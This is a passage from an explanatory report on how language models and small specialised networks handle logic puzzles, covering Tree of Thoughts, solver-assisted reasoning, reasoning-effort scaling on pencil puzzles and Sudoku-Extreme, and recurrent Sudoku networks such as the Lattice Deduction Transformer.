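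How well a model recovers from errors still depends on how hard the problem is. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), planted errors noticeably harmed every model except DeepSeek-R1. Yet in *TopoBench*, the newer DeepSeek V3.2 rarely recovered from a wrong start on hard puzzles. A wrong path in a puzzle may break no rule for many moves, so it can be harder to notice than an arithmetic slip, which is visible on the page.

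### Tree of Thoughts

Yao's group moved part of the work out of the model. In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 suggests steps and judges them, while an ordinary program keeps a record of the alternatives and decides which to pursue. On the Game of 24, the method works as follows:

1. The program gives GPT-4 the four numbers and asks for possible first equations. One suggestion might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
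2. For each suggestion, GPT-4 rates whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times to reduce the effect of chance.
3. The program keeps the five most promising sets of numbers and drops the others.
4. The program repeats the process for the second and third equations, after which only one number remains.

If the next step is 10 − 4 = 6, the remaining numbers are 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 completes the solution. When one line of calculation fails, the program can continue with another, so GPT-4 doesn't have to notice the failure and backtrack on its own.

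| Method, all with GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Vote among 100 chains of thought | 9% |
| Up to 10 revisions, told each time whether the answer is right | 27% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one set of numbers per step | 45% |
| At least one of 100 chains of thought is right | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five sets per step | 74% |

The 49% is the most useful comparison because a program can easily pick a correct equation out of 100 attempts. Tree of Thoughts did much better than that, so its advantage does not come only from making more attempts. It also drops bad first steps before wasting attempts on them.

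GPT-4 rated steps well enough for this search, even though it was poor at checking finished answers. The ratings only have to favour good steps on average, because the search keeps five alternatives and can tolerate some mistakes. Rating also gets easier as fewer numbers remain, since with two left GPT-4 has only a few combinations to consider. The method still needs a capable model, and GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the games with it.

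The search was less successful on 5 by 5 crosswords, which take up to ten steps. The program tried one sequence of answers at a time and backtracked when GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue had no possible answer. It completed 4 of 20 crosswords and got 60% of the words right. Without backtracking, it completed one crossword and got 20% of the words right. GPT-4 also made the program abandon good positions, sometimes because it mistook a rare but correct word for an impossible one. Such misjudgments can make the search fail even if the program carries out the backtracking perfectly.

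### A Sudoku search with a program in charge

Long, working independently of Yao's group, had the program detect errors as well. In this Sudoku version, GPT-3.5 receives a partly filled grid and fills in a few more cells. The program then checks the rows and columns for repeated digits. If it finds one, it restores the previous grid and prompts the model again. It also goes back a step after five failed continuations of a grid, and it gives up after 100 exchanges with the model.

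The system solved all ten of the 3 by 3 grids, nine of the 4 by 4 and eight of the 5 by 5. On the larger sizes, GPT-3.5 with worked examples solved only five out of ten.

The language model's contribution is less clear. The program already stored the grids, enforced the rules and controlled the backtracking. If it had tried the digits in order, it would have been a complete Sudoku solver and could have solved all 30 grids almost instantly. Long compared the system only with prompts, not with a version that picks digits at random. Long's example 4 by 4 puzzle can also be solved without guessing, so a solver that made no mistakes would never backtrack on it.

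The program also detected errors late. It checked for repeated digits, but not for cells with no possible digit left, so it would have accepted all nine wrong digits in the earlier 4 by 4 example. Long suspects this weakness caused the system's failures.

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that tracks what is still possible and so finds contradictions sooner. The model states one conclusion at a time, such as that Alice owns the cat. The program rejects the conclusion if it conflicts with earlier ones, and otherwise fills in whatever follows from it by elimination. A second version also points the model to the unknown with the fewest possibilities left, the rule Norvig's Sudoku solver uses.

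Claude Haiku solved 12 of 14 logic puzzles with the first version and all 14 with the second. With an ordinary chain of thought it solved none. That score is hard to trust, because the model solved two puzzles when it answered directly, and Usmanova and colleagues describe a case where it reasoned correctly and then garbled the final answer. Comparing the two versions is more informative. In a further test, hints about where to look next helped the model more than checks on its conclusions, which suggests that it often got stuck without making a false deduction. In both versions, the program does a large part of the deduction.

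### Proposals from the model, checks from outside

Kambhampati's group turned the idea of an outside checker into a general design called LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a complete plan or solution, one or more outside programs check it, and the model tries again if it fails a check. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that language models "cannot plan themselves" but are useful sources of ideas and approximate knowledge.

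If the checkers are correct and cover every rule, the system never accepts a wrong answer, but it may still fail to find a right one. Stechly's experiments used a simple version of this design, and GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the Game of 24 puzzles even with a perfect checker.

A checker can only accept an answer that the model proposes. On the largest house puzzles, even 128 attempts by GPT-4o seldom included the solution. Proposing complete grids works even less well for a hard Sudoku, because one mistake among about 55 digits makes the whole grid wrong. The checker would have to assess partial grids and identify the model's mistakes, which is much of what a solver does.

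### Translating the puzzle for a solver

In the last remedy, the model only has to state the problem in a formal language, and a solver such as Z3 does the whole search for the answer.

*Tools Are All You Need* (Kautz, 2024) shows how GPT-4 can use an outside solver. In one puzzle, three owners with three pets live in a row of houses. In its written reasoning, GPT-4 found an arrangement that fits the clues, but then chose another in which the dog lives next to the cat, which a clue forbids. Kautz then told GPT-4 how to call a satisfiability solver. GPT-4 translated the puzzle into true-or-false statements, such as "Alice owns house A", and conditions that link them, such as "if the cat is in house B, the dog is in neither A nor C". The solver returned a valid arrangement, and GPT-4 explained it in plain English.

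GPT-4 made mistakes when translating other puzzles. In one about four ambassadors, it left out the unstated rule that no two of them share a property, until Kautz added a general explanation of such puzzles to the prompt. Another puzzle asked whether a conclusion must be true. GPT-4 added the conclusion to the list of conditions, which tests only whether it can be true. The correct method is to add the negation of the conclusion and check whether the solver finds a contradiction. GPT-4 used this method after Kautz explained it.

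An outside solver can help ordinary models a great deal. *Logic.py* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B solved 24.9% of the 1,000 house puzzles alone and 91.4% with a constraint solver. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) notes that the model in this system can also respond to the solver's feedback. Sudoku should suit the approach even better, because the rules are the same in every puzzle. In PuzzleLM, a system by Maiya and colleagues, a language model writes one program for a whole class of puzzles, such as Sudoku. The program turns each new puzzle into constraints for the solver Z3, so the model doesn't have to translate each one itself.

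Reasoning models often do better without a solver. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested six models on house puzzles and three kinds of scheduling problem. Four were reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. These four did worse when writing a program than when solving the problem directly in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and problem type.

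Translation also got harder as the problems grew, even though the solver now did the search. In most cases, accuracy on the problems with the most constraints was less than half that on those with the fewest. Most errors of meaning were wrongly stated constraints, such as a wrong time for a meeting. Error messages helped the models repair programs that crashed or found no solution. But a program with a wrong constraint may run normally and return a wrong answer, which gives the model no sign that the program needs repair.

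### Who solved the puzzle?

When a solver program returns a correct answer, the language model may have already worked it out. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models that were told to translate the problem and leave the solving to the program. In 85% of the attempts, the model worked on the solution in its chain of thought anyway, usually until it had a complete answer.

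Most of the programs then computed the answer independently. About 9% reused at least part of the model's own answer, and a few just printed it. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, while 32% of the 84 independent programs were. When the answer is right, a user who sees only the output can't tell whether the program computed it or printed the model's answer.

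The researchers also hid the puzzle's values from the models and supplied those values only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the solving in the chain of thought without lowering accuracy, so the models didn't need to solve the problems themselves to write programs that solved them.

### Does success with a tool count as reasoning?

Kautz argues that an outside solver can close the gap, or at least that a language model with tools needs nothing more for intelligence. In this view, the model supplies quick, intuitive thinking, and the tools can supply the deliberate kind. People spent two thousand years developing formal logic and seventy years automating it, and Kautz considers it perverse to rebuild a theorem prover inside a neural network. A commenter on the multiplication contest similarly compared using GPT-4 for arithmetic to eating soup with a fork. The organiser replied that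 people have no built-in method for multiplying large numbers either, but manage it with pen and paper.

Stechly and colleagues see the model mainly as a generator of ideas and credit the gains to the outside checker. The Apple team's ban on tools reflects a similar view.

The comparison with pen and paper fits chain of thought better than it fits solvers. Paper stores a person's intermediate results, but the person still makes every deduction. Someone who types a Sudoku into a solver app gets the solution without making any. The experiment with hidden values shows that a model can also succeed without making the deductions, so a high score with a solver is evidence that the model translates problems well, but almost no evidence of how long a chain of deductions it can sustain.

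Translating a problem for a solver still takes some reasoning. A model has to notice unstated rules, choose what to represent, and distinguish what must be true from what may be true. It may also have to work out why a program failed, as o4-mini did when a simulation exposed the flaw in its river-crossing plan. Someone who needs a timetable doesn't need to care whether the model or the solver did the deducing, as long as someone has checked the constraints. But the difference matters a great deal for the claim that language models lack a System 2, and only tests without solvers test that claim directly.

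## Can scale close the gap?

More computation while answering has closed much of the gap on logic puzzles, at least for models trained to use it, while making ordinary models larger has closed very little. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved one of 300 pencil puzzles with its reasoning turned off and 81 at its highest reasoning effort. In October 2026, newer models solved roughly half of a sample of very hard Sudokus, and in nearly half of their failures they returned no answer.

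### Size, training and inference-time compute

Developers can scale a language model by giving it more parameters, training it longer on reasoning problems, or letting the trained model write more before it answers. A new model often combines all three, so its score alone doesn't show which one helped.

To isolate the effect of size, a tester needs large and small versions of a model with similar training. On the hard puzzles about who lives in which house, the largest Llama 3.1 model solved hardly any more than the smallest, and the Mystery-Zebra results were mixed. *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, in which Waugh tested 51 models, adds a little evidence on reasoning models. Two Qwen reasoning models with 80 and 235 billion parameters each solved one of the 300 puzzles, but the puzzles were so hard for both that a real difference in ability might not have shown.

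The effect of training on reasoning is hard to separate from that of inference-time compute, because the training teaches a model to write a long chain of thought. Apple's comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 came closest to separating them, because the two models share a network and R1 did better on medium-sized puzzles even with the same number of tokens.

Inference-time compute is the easiest of the three to test, because a tester can run one model at several levels of reasoning effort.

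### One model at five levels of effort

Waugh drew on 62,231 puzzles from puzz.link, a Japanese puzzle site, and picked 15 from each of 20 common kinds, including sudoku and norinori. In norinori, the solver shades cells so that every outlined region contains exactly two shaded cells and every shaded cell touches exactly one other shaded cell. A solver program confirmed that each puzzle has a single solution. People on the site seldom post solutions, so the models probably hadn't seen the answers in training.

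In the basic test, a model received the rules, a solved example and the puzzle as text. It had one attempt to give a complete list of moves, each written as a mouse click or drag on the grid. In a second test, it could make moves step by step and get feedback from a program.

| GPT-5.2's reasoning effort | Solved in one attempt | No answer returned | Solved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 300 (0.3%) | 0 | 0 of 30 |
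| Low | 7 of 300 (2.3%) | 0 | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| Medium | 28 of 300 (9.3%) | 0 | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| High | 62 of 300 (20.7%) | 3 | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Highest | 81 of 300 (27.0%) | 132 | 47 of 84 (56.0%) |

The second column is strong evidence that inference-time compute helps, because the model and the puzzles stay the same from row to row. Waugh describes the rise as an 81-fold improvement, but that ratio depends on the single puzzle solved in the first row. If the model had happened to solve two, the improvement would have been about 40-fold. The prompt also didn't forbid GPT-5.2 from writing some working in its reply, so the first row is not strictly a test of answers without working.

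Extra effort became less efficient at the highest level. Based on the average cost of an attempt, each solved puzzle cost about $3 at low effort, $5 at medium and high effort, and $14 at the highest.

### Runs that never finished

At the highest effort, GPT-5.2 returned no answer on 132 of the 300 puzzles, or 44%. These requests all ended after one to four hours, most after two to three, so Waugh suspects that a server time limit cut them off. (Waugh's text gives the failure rate as 35%, which matches the rate in the feedback test, 29 of 84.)

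The score of 27.0% counts all unfinished runs as failures. GPT-5.2 solved 48% of the 168 puzzles it did answer, but that probably overestimates its ability, because the unfinished puzzles were probably harder than average. If it had solved every unfinished puzzle given more time, it would have scored 71%. The time limit therefore makes it unclear how much the highest setting added.

### Feedback on each move

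In the feedback test, a program updated the board after each move. The model could request a check, which showed any rule it had broken and where, such as two adjacent shaded cells in a puzzle that forbids them. The model could also clear the board and start again. Half of the runs took 29 turns or more, and the longest took 1,221.

The scores in the last column of the table come from different sets of puzzles. Most models attempted 30 puzzles of only four kinds, while Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026) explains that the top models attempted 84. The rise from 36.7% at high effort to 56.0% at the highest can't be attributed to effort alone, because the puzzles also changed.

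A fairer comparison uses the same 84 puzzles in both tests. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved 17 of them in one attempt and 47 with feedback. Claude Opus 4.6, with long chain of thought enabled, improved only from 24 to 28. But 33 of its 84 feedback runs ended in a technical failure, so its small gain may reflect connection problems more than the model's ability.

Part of GPT-5.2's gain may also have a technical cause. In the basic test, it had to do all its reasoning within one request, which the server could cut off. With feedback, it could spread the work over many requests, and the longest run by any model lasted more than 14 hours.

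Feedback could also help a model without a long chain of thought. With that turned off, Opus 4.6 solved none of 30 puzzles in one attempt, but solved 9 with feedback. GPT-5.2 with no reasoning solved none even with feedback. Opus 4.6 could read back its moves and the updated boards, which partly replaced a chain of thought, and the program did the checking.

Some of these solutions took a lot of trial and error. Approximate Labs describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one puzzle after 214 calls to the program and 62 fresh starts. A success like this shows persistence and an ability to use error messages, but doesn't require a long deduction without mistakes.

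### What made a pencil puzzle hard

Waugh also checked whether puzzles with longer solutions were harder, but the number of moves explained only about 9% of the variation in solve rates. How far a standard file-compression program could shrink the list of moves explained about 39%. Solutions with repetitive patterns compress well, and models solved those puzzles more often.

This supports the earlier distinction between length and difficulty, although it is only a correlation and the kind of puzzle affects both measures. Solve rates differed greatly between kinds of puzzle. Across both tests, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved all 15 norinori puzzles but 5 of the 15 Sudokus, while for three other kinds no model solved more than one.

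### New versions at the same setting

Comparing successive versions of a model gives some idea of what better training adds. OpenAI's ordinary models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 solved none of the 300 puzzles in one attempt. Its early reasoning models o1 and o3 solved two and nine. At medium effort, GPT-5 solved 18, GPT-5.1 solved 23 and GPT-5.2 solved 28. The scores rose steadily, but a difference of five puzzles between neighbouring versions could be luck.

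Anthropic's models improved more. With the long chain of thought turned on, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 18 puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 82. With it turned off, both models solved only one puzzle each. Anthropic's changes between the two versions greatly improved the model's extended reasoning but hardly improved its immediate answers.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The average cost of an attempt rose from $0.78 to $3.18, which suggests that Opus 4.6 also wrote much more. A model that has learned to work productively for longer will use more inference-time compute at the same nominal setting, so the two kinds of scale tend to grow together. The companies also don't publish the sizes of these models, so a larger network may have contributed.

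### Very hard Sudokus in April and October 2026

Davis and colleagues, who trained the small language model on Sudoku-Extreme, also gave puzzles from that collection to leading language models. They prompted each model with the 9 by 9 grid and told it to reply with only the solution, so any working had to happen in its separate chain of thought.

In April, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 were tested on 200 puzzles each and solved none. In October, three newer models were tested on 50 puzzles at high reasoning effort, with a limit of 100,000 tokens and one hour per puzzle.

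| Model, October 2026 | Solved | 95% confidence interval | No answer | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 of 50 (68%) | 54% to 79% | 6 | 28,336 | $1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 of 50 (54%) | 40% to 67% | 14 | 50,794 | $1.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 of 50 (44%) | 31% to 58% | 11 | 18,797 | $0.19 |

The confidence intervals show how far the scores could be off because of the small sample. They are wide enough that Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 may be luck, but they stay far from zero, so chance can't explain the difference from April.

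Using more tokens did not guarantee a higher score. Opus 5.5 used nearly twice as many tokens as Astra and solved fewer puzzles. It also reached the token limit on 14 puzzles. It would have scored 82% if it had solved all of those, so the limit may have lowered its score by a lot or very little. Provider errors left the two OpenAI models without answers on 6 and 11 puzzles, in some cases after as long as 52 minutes. Excluding unanswered puzzles, Astra solved 77%, Opus 5.5 75% and Sol 56%.

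Most of the wrong answers broke the rules of Sudoku by repeating a digit in a row, column or box. There were 12 such grids from Sol, 4 from Astra and 3 from Opus 5.5. A few other answers changed one of the given digits. A model can find a repeated digit by reading through the finished grid, and Sol used less than a fifth of its token allowance on average. Its output alone doesn't show whether it skipped this check or found the repeated digit and answered anyway.

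These solutions are still expensive. The cost per solved puzzle is about 43 cents for Sol and $2 for Astra. An ordinary solver program finishes the same task in under a millisecond, and small networks built for Sudoku also do it far more cheaply.

### What April's zeros may mean

No model took both tests, and Davis and colleagues don't report the reasoning effort or token limit they used in April. The scores of 0% in April and 68% six months later are therefore not directly comparable. If the April models had little or no room for a chain of thought, their zeros would mostly reflect what models can do when they answer at once.

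Snowflake Sudoku, another puzzle in the same two tests, makes this more plausible. Its grid consists of hexagons, each divided into six triangular cells. The digits 1 to 6 must all appear in each hexagon and around each point where three hexagons meet. The October models solved 96% to 100% of a hard selection of these puzzles, using only 2,300 to 3,800 tokens on average. The April models solved none of 200, although their set included puzzles with extra digits filled in to make them easier.

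It would be surprising if six months of progress alone took models from solving none of such short puzzles to solving nearly all of them. GPT-5.2, which is older than GPT-5.4, had already solved a third of Waugh's ordinary Sudokus at its highest effort. The April settings or the answer format therefore probably explain some of the zeros, and the improvement during 2026 was probably real but smaller than the difference between the two sets of scores.

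Even without that comparison, the October results show that accuracy still falls as puzzles get harder. The same three models, with the same settings, were almost perfect on hard Snowflake puzzles but missed between a third and a bit more than half of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. A simple program typically needs three guesses to solve one of these Snowflake puzzles, while the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles require far more backtracking. Accuracy also fell with difficulty in 2025, but the fall now begins with much harder puzzles.

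### Lower scores on mazes

The October models did worse on mazes. Davis and colleagues gave them 30 by 30 grids of characters and asked them to mark a shortest path from start to goal. Astra and Opus 5.5 each solved 26%, and Sol solved 12%.

Each model failed to produce a proper grid for 16 to 18 of the 50 mazes, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. These failures are weak evidence about planning, because a model has to reproduce 900 characters exactly and a single missing space makes the answer invalid.

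The most common mistake about the maze itself, made in 14 to 21 mazes per model, was to give a path that reached the goal but was longer than necessary. Finding a path is much easier than making sure no shorter one exists, because checking for a shorter one requires keeping track of many routes at once. The models stopped after 11,000 to 14,000 tokens on average, well short of their limit. Problems with reading the maze as text, keeping records and deciding when to stop may all have contributed to the errors, and the scores don't separate these causes.

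### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

In 2026, models improved on very difficult mathematics as well as on puzzles with fixed rules. FrontierMath is a collection of such mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on the hardest group, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% early in the year. All the models ran at their maximum reasoning effort, so the gain didn't come from choosing a higher setting, though the newer models may still have written more at that setting.

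ARC-AGI-3 tests a different ability, which is working out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The models often saw what a single action did but didn't infer a general rule from it. They mistook the games for familiar ones, and even after completing a level, they failed to apply what had worked to the next one.

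The scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which solved five games that no model had solved before. Opus 5 translated some of the tasks into algebra.

These results make it hard to argue that the gains on Sudoku come only from practice on Sudoku. They don't show how much each kind of scale contributed, because the models differ in training, in how long they reason and probably in size.

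### What people expected in 2024 and 2025

Before reasoning models appeared, writers on AI forums disagreed about whether scale would ever fix such failures. In 2024, optimists thought gradual improvements in reliability would fix them, because a slightly lower error rate per step lets a model complete much longer chains of reasoning.

Sceptics pointed to Blocksworld, where larger models did better on the ordinary version but even the largest almost always failed the renamed one. To them, this suggested that a larger model had merely seen more examples. A weakness of the test was that the new names produced odd sentences in which one object could "feast" another, which people would find confusing too.

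One forecaster in this debate gave a 75% chance that models would keep improving at Blocksworld and the earlier ARC puzzles as they scaled, but was less sure whether scale could produce general reasoning, or careful step-by-step thought that works in new situations. Within months, o1-preview did much better on both versions of Blocksworld, and the forecaster took this as significant evidence that language models were capable of general reasoning. o1-preview had been trained to reason at length, while much of the debate had been about making networks larger.

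A similar discussion in spring 2025 concerned a small sliding puzzle. Each piece can move into an empty neighbouring square, and the goal is to get from one given arrangement to another in as few moves as possible.

```
Start:                     Target:
Sun    Leaf    (empty)     Snake    Star     Flower
Bell   Snake   Star        (empty)  Sun      (empty)
(empty) Flower (empty)     Leaf     (empty)  Bell
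```

The answer is 15. Sun, Snake and Star are each two squares from their targets, counted along rows and columns, and Leaf, Bell and Flower are each three squares away. Each move brings one piece at most one square closer, so any solution needs at least 15 moves, and a 15-move solution exists.

The writer who posed the puzzle had seen leading models fail at it and gave a 70% chance that reasoning models would not fix such failures, but lowered this to at most 30% during the discussion. OpenAI's o4-mini, released at about that time, gave the right number and a valid list of moves. It cited a systematic search rather than the simple argument from distances, so it may have run a program. Another OpenAI model, o3, did write one. A person who tried the puzzle in plain text, without drawing or copying, also found it hard and reached the right answer only after several mistakes about where the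 pieces were.

One participant argued that models would fail less often as their chains of thought grew longer. The longest chains at the time were between 30,000 and 70,000 tokens, and the participant expected gains to continue up to about a million. The October Sudoku scores fit the first part of that forecast but can't show whether the rest is right, because Davis and colleagues stopped every model at 100,000 tokens. Opus 5.5 reached that limit before finishing 14 of its 50 puzzles.

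## What do small networks built for Sudoku show?

Networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, trained only on Sudoku, solve between 55% and nearly all of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. Some consist of transformer layers, so the transformer design doesn't rule out this kind of reasoning. All of the networks process the grid many times before they answer. Most are very narrow, though, and the two best known solve no 4 by 4 puzzles after training on 9 by 9 ones.

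### The claim that transformers cannot do it

In May 2026, the head of the company Pathway argued in TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* that reasoning under constraints is "precisely what the transformer architecture cannot do". According to the article, a language model commits to a choice with every token, has too little internal space to keep several possibilities open, and can reconsider a dead end only by writing out every thought. The article concludes that developers need a new architecture because more parameters and longer chains of thought would not help. Pathway is developing such an architecture, called BDH or Dragon Hatchling, so its head has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

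The article's main evidence is that o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme. Those scores come from Sapient Intelligence, which has a rival design, and the models date from early 2025. In October 2026, newer language models solved about half of a sample from the collection. That result counts against the claim that language models cannot solve these puzzles, but companies don't publish the designs of their leading models, so small networks with published designs are a clearer test.

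Pathway (2026) reports that BDH solved 97.4% of about 250,000 very hard Sudokus without a chain of thought. The figure comes from internal data, and Pathway doesn't explain in the announcement how it trained the model or how well the same model handles language. Even if the figure is right, it isn't evidence that transformers can't do the same.

### Going over the grid again

An ordinary transformer runs its layers once for each token it writes. A recurrent network runs a small stack of layers, feeds the result back into the same stack together with the original puzzle, and repeats this many times. In the notation of Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, slightly simplified,

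*Z*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *H*(*X*, *Z*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *X* is the puzzle, *Z*<sub>*t*</sub> is the network's internal draft after *t* repetitions, and *H* is the same set of layers every time. A final layer can turn any draft into a complete grid. The network works on all cells at once, so unlike a language model, it can change any of its earlier digits in the next repetition. During training, developers compare drafts from several stages with the correct solution, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it receives.

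Four of these networks have the following scores on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Network | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 87.4% |
| Flow Reasoning Model | 7 million | 99.5% |
| Lattice Deduction Transformer | 0.8 million | 99.999% |

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has two parts, inspired by the different speeds at which parts of the brain work. The fast part updates its draft several times for each update of the slow part, and only the slow part produces the answer. The Tiny Recursive Model replaces both with one two-layer network that alternately updates a working state and an answer. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports that a version with a single state scored 3.8 points higher than the paper's own copy of the Tiny Recursive Model, so the two-part hierarchy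 is probably not essential.

These small networks become very deep by reusing their layers. The Tiny model runs its two layers 21 times in each of 16 rounds, so a puzzle passes through 672 layers. Freinschlag and colleagues found that a version of the model solved 2.5% of the puzzles after one round, 72% after 16 and 80% after 128.

The first two scores in the table vary with the training run and the version. In other groups' tests, the Hierarchical model scored between 55% and 64%, and the Tiny model scored between 72% and 88%. The version of the Tiny model that scored 87.4% doesn't use attention, a defining part of the transformer design, so it is a poor counterexample to a claim about transformers. The Hierarchical model is a better counterexample because both of its parts are transformer blocks.

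### Revising a draft or guessing again?

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the Hierarchical model's answers did not improve gradually. The study suggests that the model in effect keeps guessing until a guess works, and that more repetitions help mainly by allowing more guesses. Consistent with this, Karasawa and Ichikawa saw the number of correct cells move up and down between 46 and 63 for all 16 rounds on two puzzles that the model never solved.

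A network can also get stuck on a wrong grid. In *Flow Reasoning Models*, Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) started with a flow model, which turns random noise into a solution in small steps. It solved 13% of the puzzles. Feeding each predicted grid back into the network raised this to 33%. Further repetitions didn't help, because the network often settled on a wrong grid and became more confident in it.

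The earlier solve rate was only 33% because the network had been trained only on drafts it made in a single pass, but in use it had to correct drafts it had already revised many times. When Helbling and colleagues trained it on drafts from its own repeated revisions, the average solve rate rose to 99.2%. The network's design, its size and the kind of feedback stayed the same, so the design had not caused the low rate.

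### How the Lattice Deduction Transformer works

The best network in the table, by Davis and colleagues, keeps its draft in a form that a person can read. For each cell, it records which digits are still possible, much as a player pencils in candidates. A solution attempt runs as follows:

1. The program starts with the given digits and allows every digit from 1 to 9 in each blank cell.
2. The network runs its four transformer layers 16 times. It then gives every remaining candidate a score for how likely it is to be possible, and gives the whole grid a score for how likely it is to contain a contradiction.
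3. The program deletes every candidate that scores below about 0.1.
4. If the contradiction score is above 0.6, or some cell has no candidates left, the program abandons the attempt and restarts from the original puzzle.
5. If every cell has exactly one candidate, the program returns the grid as its answer.
6. Otherwise it picks a random undecided cell, fixes the digit that the network rates highest there, and goes back to step 2.

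The program runs 64 attempts at each puzzle in parallel. The attempts differ because they guess in different cells and because the program shuffles the digits and rotates or mirrors the grid at random before each step. If no attempt succeeds within a set number of steps, the program gives no answer.

The contradiction score can prevent a lot of wasted work. In the earlier 4 by 4 example, a network that detected that the puzzle had become unsolvable after the wrong 3 at r2c4 could stop before placing any of the eight wrong digits that followed.

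Davis and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles with their solutions, without programming in the rules. They created more examples by relabelling the digits and rotating the grids. At each training step, the network had to keep the candidates that belong to a solution and delete the rest. They trained it on positions from its own attempts, including failed guesses, and on positions in which they had deliberately entered wrong digits. Training took 13 minutes on a single chip.

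The system solved 99.988% of the 422,786 test puzzles with up to 1,000 steps per puzzle, and 99.999% with up to 10,000. Three trained copies made 1.27 million attempts in total and gave four wrong answers. In all other attempts, they either solved the puzzle or gave no answer.

This reliability depends on both the unequal penalties and the contradiction score. Davis and colleagues normally penalised the network eight times as heavily for deleting a right digit as for keeping a wrong one, because a deleted digit can't come back within an attempt. With equal penalties, the solve rate fell to 26%. In a separate test, removing the contradiction score lowered it to 27% and made every failure a wrong answer instead of no answer. Ordinary language models similarly failed to spot dead ends when they judged half-filled grids, almost always treating them as solvable.

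An ordinary program stores the candidates, decides when to guess and restarts after a contradiction, so the transformer doesn't solve most of these puzzles by itself. But the transformer learned the deductions, picks the digit to guess and usually detects the contradiction. In the earlier Sudoku system built around GPT-3.5, the program detected contradictions. With more training, the networks needed to guess less, and the best-trained ones solved 11% of the puzzles in their first step.

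### Repetition or depth?

Davis and colleagues also varied how many times the network runs its four layers in each step. They trained these versions for half as long as the main one.

| Runs through the four layers per step | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% |
| 2 | 93.4% |
| 4 | 99.7% |
| 8 | 99.98% |
| 16 | 99.9% |

All five versions have the same number of parameters, so network size doesn't explain the fall from 99.9% to 48%. A lack of training isn't the main cause either. The single-run version reached 97.6% with four times the computation of the 16-run version and 3.8 million training puzzles. It could still guess and restart, so even 48% is far more than it could solve in one pass. It needed about 43 times as many network calls per solved puzzle as the 16-run version, because it deduced less each time and had to guess more.

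But the layers don't have to be the same ones each time. A network with 16 different layers, each used once per step, solved 99.7% of puzzles with the same amount of training computation. A network with as many parameters, but in four wider layers, solved only 61%. The number of layers that a position passes through therefore mattered more than repetition or the number of parameters. The repeated network reached that depth with only a quarter of the 16-layer network's parameters. It was also more reliable, with no wrong answers in 30,720 puzzles, while the 16-layer network gave 17 in 12,288.

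This agrees with the theory that the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a network can take in one pass. The difference is larger without an outside search. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained several networks on the same Sudoku-Extreme data as the Hierarchical model. Two transformers that reuse their layers solved 51% and 48% of 500 test puzzles, while a plain transformer that answered in a single pass solved almost none.

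The TechRadar article's claim is thus roughly right about a small transformer that has to fill in the whole grid in one pass, but wrong about the transformer design, because the same kind of layers succeed when they can work on their own results. The objection that a transformer can't keep several possibilities open is also wrong, because the Lattice Deduction Transformer tracks up to nine candidates in every cell. Chain of thought lets a language model's layers work on earlier results, but it is slower and takes more computation, and the article has a better case on that point.

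### Ordinary transformers that learn from worked solutions

A small, ordinary transformer, which writes one token after another, can solve Sudoku with a chain of thought if it trains on the right examples. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on solutions written in the order in which a solver program had filled the cells. The solver used seven techniques that people use and tried the simpler ones first. A model that writes in this order doesn't have to write a digit before the ones that determine it.

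The model learned to apply the techniques, but it sometimes filled a difficult cell incorrectly when an easy one was available. Because the training examples contained only correct moves and no failed guesses, the model could not recover from mistakes or solve puzzles that need more than the seven techniques.

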